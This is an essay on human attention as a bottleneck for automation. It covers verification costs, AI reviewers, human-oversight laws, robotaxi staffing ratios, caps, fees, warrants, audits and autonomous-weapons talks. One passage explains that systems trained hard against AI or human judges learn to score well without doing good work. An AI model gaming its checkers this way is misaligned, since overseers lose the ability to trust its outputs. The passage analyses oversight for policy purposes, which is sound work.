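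Checking could also become more expensive, because people learn to judge work by doing it and firms are automating the junior jobs where they learn. In the simplest version of the model, if practice falls by half and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by half and the cost of checking doubles. If experience fades by 10% a year, half of that fall takes about seven years. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray mentions research cited in the paper which found that employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by around 16%. That is consistent with firms automating junior jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

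### What the model takes for granted

The gap widens largely because of how Catalini and colleagues set up the model. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify. An extension lets AI do the checking at low cost, but it adds a penalty for mistakes that the checker shares with the machine it checks, and assumes that the penalty is large. There are good reasons to expect shared mistakes, but experiments are needed to measure how large they are.

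The model also takes wages, budgets for checking and the growth of computing power as given. The basic model treats each task as either checked or unchecked, while most owners check a sample. The charts show illustrative curves, not estimates from data. Catalini and colleagues leave the full treatment of their extensions to a later version.

Even if the model is right about the bottleneck, the limit may be very high. If machines did 99% of the work and people did only the last 1%, each person's output could rise a hundredfold.

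Catalini and colleagues argue that their theory explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first, because people can check the results in seconds. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, makes the same argument about work AI has yet to take over: "The model can do the work; the friction is in checking".

The symptom view predicts much the same pattern, because work that is easy to check is also easier for AI to learn. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems if a computer can mark the answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers as not good enough, so a shortage of reviewers was not the problem in that case.

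### More ideas than scientists can test

Some of the best evidence on how work shifts when machines take over part of it comes from science. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They mostly put that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

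Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports a survey of scientists in which 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may overrepresent keen users of AI.

The scientists also spend some of the time they save checking what the AI produced. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that, among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. Checking therefore uses up some of the attention saved, but more than half of these scientists keep at least three quarters of the time.

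Scientists check some AI answers more carefully than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may also have checked some of the other answers outside the chat.

The backlog is weaker evidence for the thesis than it first appears, because testing a hypothesis takes more than attention. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, explains that in physical fields, checking the AI's output means running the experiment. To find out whether a predicted protein works, a biologist has to make it and test it in living cells, which takes equipment, materials and weeks of waiting. Hall adds that robots can so far do only a few kinds of experiment, and that automated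 laboratories can be extremely expensive. In these fields the limit is partly hardware. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof.

A longer list of ideas may also be a good thing, since a laboratory can pick the best ones to test. How much this helps depends on how well scientists can tell good ideas from bad before the experiment. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing the highest-scoring idea from a list:

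average gain = accuracy of the judge × average gain with a perfect judge

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality of the ideas. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 ideas is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 100 is 2.5 better. A judge with an accuracy of 0.5 who picks from 100 ideas gains only 1.25, less than the 1.5 a perfect judge gains from 10. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though many seemed worth considering.

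When scientists publish results, readers also have to spend time checking them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while everyone who wants to rely on it has to check it again. If 20 readers each spend two hours checking a paper that took an afternoon to generate, they spend a full working week in total.

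### Whether AI reviewers end the shortage

If people can't keep up, AI systems could do the checking, and in some cases they already do it well. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested AI reviewers that judge whether an agent has done its job. The best one, which examined the record of the agent's steps and what the agent had changed, reached a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.97. A reviewer that read only the agent's response never scored above 0.70 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

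Checking by machine still costs money. *VEX-Bench* (2026) had language models write misinformation and an AI agent fact-check it. With one Anthropic model, an article cost 1.38 cents to write and 17.89 cents to check, or 13 times as much. With the cheapest models, checking cost over 100 times as much as writing. Web searches made up about two thirds of the cost of checking.

At these prices, $100 pays for writing and checking about 520 articles. If writing became free, the same money would cover about 560, but if checking became half as expensive, it would cover about 970. Similarly, *NOVA* (2026) argues that when checking costs much more than generating, the pace of discovery in general depends mainly on how much people can check.

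Even so, 18 cents buys only about half a minute of a person's time at $20 an hour, and few people could fact-check an article that quickly. Checking by machine is therefore very cheap compared with checking by hand, though it is expensive compared with writing by machine.

The cost of machine checking also depends on the share of steps checked. According to *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), having a model check every step of a coding agent's work made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much. Checking only some steps costs less, and it can partly pay for itself by catching mistakes early and so shortening the run. If the agent's own model checks 15% of the steps, the run has to be 22% shorter to break even. If the checker is almost free, the run has to be only 10% shorter. The largest reductions in run length in the tests were 17% and 19%, so a cheap, occasional checker could save money.

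Somebody still has to check how well the AI reviewer works, but they can do this with a random sample that doesn't need to grow with the system. To measure an error rate of about 1% to within a fifth of a percentage point, a person has to check about 9,500 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that takes roughly 80 hours, whether the system makes a million decisions a month or a billion. The human time per decision can therefore fall almost to zero while people still have a good estimate of how often the system is wrong.

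This is the best reason to think that much of the attention cost can disappear. But a sample that covers all decisions may contain hardly any in Latvian, so each language or type of case needs its own sample. People also have to draw new samples whenever the model changes.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If one decision in 100,000 does serious harm, a person would have to check a million decisions at random to find about ten harmful ones, which would take more than 8,000 hours.

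AI reviewers can also become less reliable when developers train other systems to satisfy them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that a good checker must use few resources and stay accurate even when a system is trained hard to get past it. It finds such checkers only in formal areas, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges both fail eventually, because the trained system learns to score well without doing good work. In these cases, people need to keep checking samples themselves, and they must know the subject well enough to recognize when a convincing answer is wrong.

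Some of the demand for attention also shifts to people the owner doesn't pay, as it did to Robodebt's benefit recipients and San Francisco's emergency dispatchers.

### Who noticed the limit

According to the thesis, nobody chose the cost of attention as a safeguard. But some people did notice it, including an American general, an Israeli intelligence commander and Justice Alito, who all described it openly.

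AI developers also discuss this limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a "new validation bottleneck in science" and tells policymakers and science funders that the most urgent question is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Anthropic had earlier made a similar point about software agents, using the term "deployment overhang".

Public officials have said less about the problem, but they have also encountered it. Robodebt's planners knew they were short of staff, and China has reportedly written the need for human attention into a staffing requirement for robotaxis. In July 2026 Wu, one of the economists behind the model of two costs, presented it at a California state senator's town hall on AI and work. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) told the audience that old assumptions about which jobs were safe from automation no longer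 held.

Most of these people saw the shortage of attention as an obstacle to useful work. Alito, unusually, said it had protected people, and Dario Amodei came close to saying the same during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Kapoor and colleagues describe people who use bottlenecks such as regulation and professional norms to blunt the effects of AI. Those bottlenecks can be defended in public, but it is much harder to campaign for keeping a task slow and expensive, especially when the same delay holds up medical research.

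## Replacing a cost with a deliberate limit

Many politicians have voted to keep a person involved in work, though few would campaign to keep that work slow and expensive. Most laws on automated decisions require a person's involvement. A few rules instead set the number of staff, limit or charge for the actions themselves, or require someone to audit the system afterwards.

### Duties of human review

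| Rule | Operative words | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design systems that "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | Hiring, credit, benefits, policing and other high-risk uses |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Platforms must decide "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means" | Users' complaints about moderation |
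| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | People have a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |

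Article 14 does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to delay. Under the final law, the duties for most high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

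Under the AI Act, the developer must let overseers stop the system and override its output, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign trained people who have the authority to step in. For face recognition and similar identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police and border agencies. This two-person check is the closest any of the four rules comes to requiring a set amount of attention, but it doesn't specify how long each person must spend.

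The GDPR also covers simpler software. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, so a European version might not count as AI, but it would still be automated processing. Article 22 has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. People can ask for a human to intervene under the first two exceptions, and a law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

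Article 20(6) takes less staff time to obey because the work depends on the number of complaints, not the number of posts. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025. Spending a minute on each would take about 7% of the working time of the 3,738 EU moderators it reported for the following half-year. But the rule applies only when users complain, and few do. "Supervision" could also mean one employee overseeing software that decides thousands of complaints.

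The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, so the time officials spend on reviews depends on how many types of weapon the Pentagon develops, not on how many shots each one fires.

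### When the law sets no minimum time

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. The owner has to employ people but can still raise the ceiling, *H/t*, by giving them less time for each case.

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against such duties in a 2022 paper, "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". Green compared what 41 policies expected of reviewers with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice. People mostly could not do what the policies required, because they followed bad advice and overrode good advice. Green also argued that the duty does harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the people who bought or built the system.

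Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted in the experiment, which supports the first objection. The case of Michigan's fraud investigators supports the second, because the agency could say that a person had been involved in thousands of findings it later reversed.

One reply is that courts can reject a review that is only nominal. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the review to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the power to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

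These rulings show that the law can apply even when human review is only nominal. But the drivers had to find out how Uber made its decisions and then pay for a lawsuit, which is far more effort than most people will make over a deleted post.

In "Humans in the Loop" (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person. A reviewer can also explain a decision, treat someone with respect or slow the process down. By that standard, a reviewer who catches few mistakes may still be worth having, though one who spends two seconds on a decision does little to slow the process.

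Green would require an agency to prove, before it adopts a system, that its reviewers can do what the agency claims, and then to submit that evidence for a public decision. This would have been a serious obstacle to Robodebt, whose pilot nobody properly evaluated. It would still allow human review where the evidence is good, as it is for breast screening.

A legislature could also write a minimum time into the duty. If each decision had to take at least five minutes, 100 reviewers working eight hours could handle at most 9,600 a day, and the owner could no longer raise that limit without hiring. Reviewers could still wait out the five minutes without thinking, so a minimum time would limit the number of decisions more reliably than it would improve them.

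### One operator for three robotaxis

China has tried to set the number of human supervisors directly. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas, if the city government approves and there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. Less autonomous taxis and all self-driving buses must carry a safety officer. The officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, which Waymo's remote agents can't do.

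Under this rule, a fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's, would need 1,000 officers on duty at all times, compared with Waymo's 70 agents. At $20 an hour and Waymo's number of rides, the officers' wages would come to about $8.40 a ride, compared with 60 cents for the agents. Passengers would probably bear most of the extra cost through higher fares or a smaller service.

The rule would have prevented one kind of failure, a backlog of requests. If San Francisco's blackout had produced 200 requests a minute, 1,000 officers taking 30 seconds per request could have answered ten times as many. But on an ordinary day, if a car needed help every 30 miles, each officer would get a request only about once every 75 minutes, and people tend to miss things during long, quiet shifts.

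China may have loosened the rule, but this is less certain. A newsletter quoted by Human Progress reports that it has, but doesn't cite a new regulation. The newsletter also reports that Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in 2025 that it had reached one remote operator for every 20 vehicles and was aiming for one per 30. The 2023 guidelines let local authorities set stricter requirements than the national ones and don't mention looser ones. Either regulators have since relaxed the ratio, or Pony.ai counts different staff from those the rule covers.

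The newsletter attributes the ratio partly to fears for the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. If that is right, the ratio may stay in place after safety no longer requires it. To set the ratio by safety needs, a regulator would have to know how often the cars request help, which the seven American companies refused to tell Senator Markey.

Regulators can also set a standard for the result. From July 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard will require self-driving systems to be at least as safe as a qualified human driver, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026). This rewards a company for improving its software, whereas a fixed ratio makes it pay for the same staff however good the software becomes. But safety is hard to prove in advance, especially in rare events such as a blackout.

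### Limits on the actions themselves

The main advantage of limiting an AI system's actions directly is that the limit doesn't rise when people spend less time checking each action. A cap of 1,000 actions a day stays at 1,000 even if the human time per action falls to zero.

| Instrument | What it limits | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | The total number of actions | Anyone with a good reason to exceed it | People open more accounts |
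| Fee | Actions worth less than the fee | Whoever acts, and poorer users most | Rich owners pay, or buyers share copies |
| Warrant | Actions a judge finds unjustified | Police and courts | Judges sign without reading closely |
| Rate limit | Actions in a short period | Users who need a sudden burst | Slow, steady harm continues |

Some organisations capped submissions soon after AI made writing much easier. In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, Amazon limited authors who publish through its Kindle service to three new books a day. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written some of the applications it received.

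Both organisations were protecting themselves, since they would have had to deal with the extra volume. This suggests that owners replace a lost limit quickly when the burden falls on their own staff or customers, and have much less reason to when it falls on strangers. The claim that nobody replaces a lost limit should therefore be narrowed to the second case.

A fee can limit mass use while barely affecting occasional use. The US federal courts charge ten cents a page for records on PACER, their website, with a maximum of $3 for most documents, and waive bills of up to $30 a quarter. Someone who looks up one neighbour usually pays nothing, while a company that copies ten million pages could owe up to $1 million. The fee in effect restores part of the obstacle that Surden described for paper court files, although it exists to pay for the system.

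A fee also puts off people with good reasons to read many records, such as researchers who study how judges behave. And it limits access only until someone buys a copy and shares it. For example, users send the documents they have bought to RECAP, a free archive run by volunteers.

Computer scientists have long hoped to stop junk email in a similar way. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message, which would take little computing time unless the sender was mailing in bulk. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated in 2004 that this would fail, because spammers could solve the puzzles on other people's hijacked computers, and a puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop some legitimate senders. A fee would be even less effective against a government, which can exempt itself or pay the money from one department to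 another.

Warrants are better suited to governments because a judge outside the police must approve them. Under the US Wiretap Act, police must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would be unlikely to work. Congress deliberately made wiretaps require human attention by making police try not to record irrelevant conversations, which often means that an officer listens live.

But judges' attention is scarce too. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley examined more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah's electronic system for a 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Judges approved nearly 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it. The high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, since police may have prepared most of the applications well, but a minute is barely enough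 time to read one. A rule like Bankston and Soltani's tenfold-cost test would help decide when police need a warrant, but it wouldn't make judges read the applications more carefully.

One warrant can also cover many people's records, as the geofence warrant in Chatrie's case did. Limiting how many people's records a warrant covers would control the scale of such searches better than limiting the number of warrants.

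Rate limits are most useful where software can do great damage before anyone reacts. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. A limit that stopped the software after a few thousand orders would have given staff time to find the fault while losing far less money. American brokers already had to have such controls, but the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's were inadequate. Owners usually have good reason to want rate limits, because they protect against accidents without reducing normal use.

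### Inefficiency on purpose

Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti, John Nelson and Lisa Shay argue in "Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement" (2015) that police should deliberately keep some inefficiency when they automate. Legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would miss most minor offences and forgive others. If software detects every offence, identifies the offender and sends the fine, the same law becomes much harsher without legislators voting to change it. People are also better than software at recognising a good excuse, and a slow process limits the damage when a rule or a program is wrong.

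The same four researchers had earlier shown how much enforcement depends on choices that a law leaves open. They gave 52 programmers the speed limits and speed readings from a real car's commute, and asked each to write software that issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. When software replaces an officer's judgement at the roadside, one programmer's choice applies to every driver.

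The main objection is that inefficient enforcement is often arbitrary. The camera operators Norris and Armstrong studied had too little time to watch everyone and spent much of it on young black men. In her 2007 article "Discretionless Policing", the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh argued for automating traffic enforcement because officers use minor violations as an excuse to stop people they already suspect. A speed camera doesn't select drivers by race, although a city can still choose which neighbourhoods get cameras.

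This objection is strong against letting officers choose their targets, but weaker against limiting how many people the police pursue. A city could run its cameras on one day in ten, chosen at random, which would keep most of the leniency without letting anyone decide who deserves it.

A legislature could also enforce the law fully and cut the penalties. Suppose police catch one speeding trip in 200 and the fine is $200. The average cost to the driver is $1 a trip. If cameras catch every trip, a $1 fine has the same average cost, while the old fine would take $400 a day from someone who speeds both ways to work. Lowering the fine is more honest than relying on officers to miss offences, and voters can see the change. But it works only for offences that a small, certain penalty can deter. It also does nothing for a driver who was speeding to a hospital, so a person still has to hear cases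 like that.

### Checking one decision in a hundred

An audit doesn't limit a system's use by itself, but the public and the owner can learn from it when a limit is necessary. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a month and gets 2% wrong. Reviewers check a random 1% of all the decisions, spend five minutes on each and recognise every mistake they see.

| | Check a random 1% | Check everything |
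|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Working time | 833 hours | 83,333 hours |
| Full-time reviewers | about 5 | about 520 |
| Errors found | about 200 | 20,000 |
| Errors left | about 19,800 | 0 |

The sample gives a good estimate of the error rate, usually between 1.7% and 2.3%. If a faulty update doubles the rate, the reviewers will find about 400 errors the next month, too many to be due to chance. But they correct only one error in a hundred, so the audit almost certainly won't help a person whose benefits the system has wrongly stopped unless somebody acts on the result.

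A random audit can help far more people than it checks when many errors share a cause. Robodebt had raised 99,404 debts through averaging by January 2017. One officer could have phoned a random 1% of those people in about three months, at half an hour a call, and would have found the fault long before finishing. Suspending the method would then have protected everyone else. An audit therefore needs a rule for what happens next, such as suspending the method if more than 3% of the sample is wrong.

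A random sample will usually miss very rare disasters, so an auditor has to look for them on purpose, for example by checking every decision to demolish a house or cut off someone's power.

EU law already requires some of this for online platforms. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that platforms must report the error rates of their automated moderation, and that the largest platforms must have an independent audit at least once a year. These platforms pay for their own audits, and must publish each auditor's report within three months of receiving it, along with an account of how they are carrying out the recommendations. The law also lets national regulators approve researchers to receive internal data from the largest platforms, which is a useful check on auditors whose fees those platforms pay.

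Audits can test the reviewers as well as the machine. Airports have long inserted images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An agency could similarly plant a few known mistakes among the cases it sends for human approval, and publish the share that its staff catch. This would answer much of Green's criticism, because the agency would be measuring whether reviewers pay attention instead of assuming it. Reviewers would also stay more alert, since they would find mistakes more often.

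### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to draft international rules on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. The states will wait until the text is drafted to decide whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

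The experts can build on the draft they had reached by December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It recommends measures to achieve this, including limits on the area where a weapon operates, how long it runs and "the number of engagements" it can carry out autonomously. The limit on engagements caps volume, and it would hold however little time a commander spent on each decision.

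The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a chairperson's statement in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but still a basis for further action.

The states have yet to settle how much human control the rules will require. The scale of an autonomous attack depends on two numbers:

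strikes per hour = human orders per hour × strikes allowed per order

A commander who gives an order every five minutes can authorise 12 strikes an hour if each order covers one strike, or 1,200 if each covers a hundred. The December draft gives no figure for how often orders may be given or how many strikes each may cover, and no minimum time for an order. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles needs more shots per order than a drone over a city. But without figures, a state could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate to its context.

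The draft's definition also leaves a gap because it covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender and Maven appear to fall outside it because officers approve the targets, even if an approval takes only 20 seconds. A state could keep a new weapon outside the definition by adding a person who approves everything.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, a few armed drones already strike on their own, but such weapons are not yet widely used. States therefore have some time to set limits before armies depend on these weapons. But the convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block the result in 2028.
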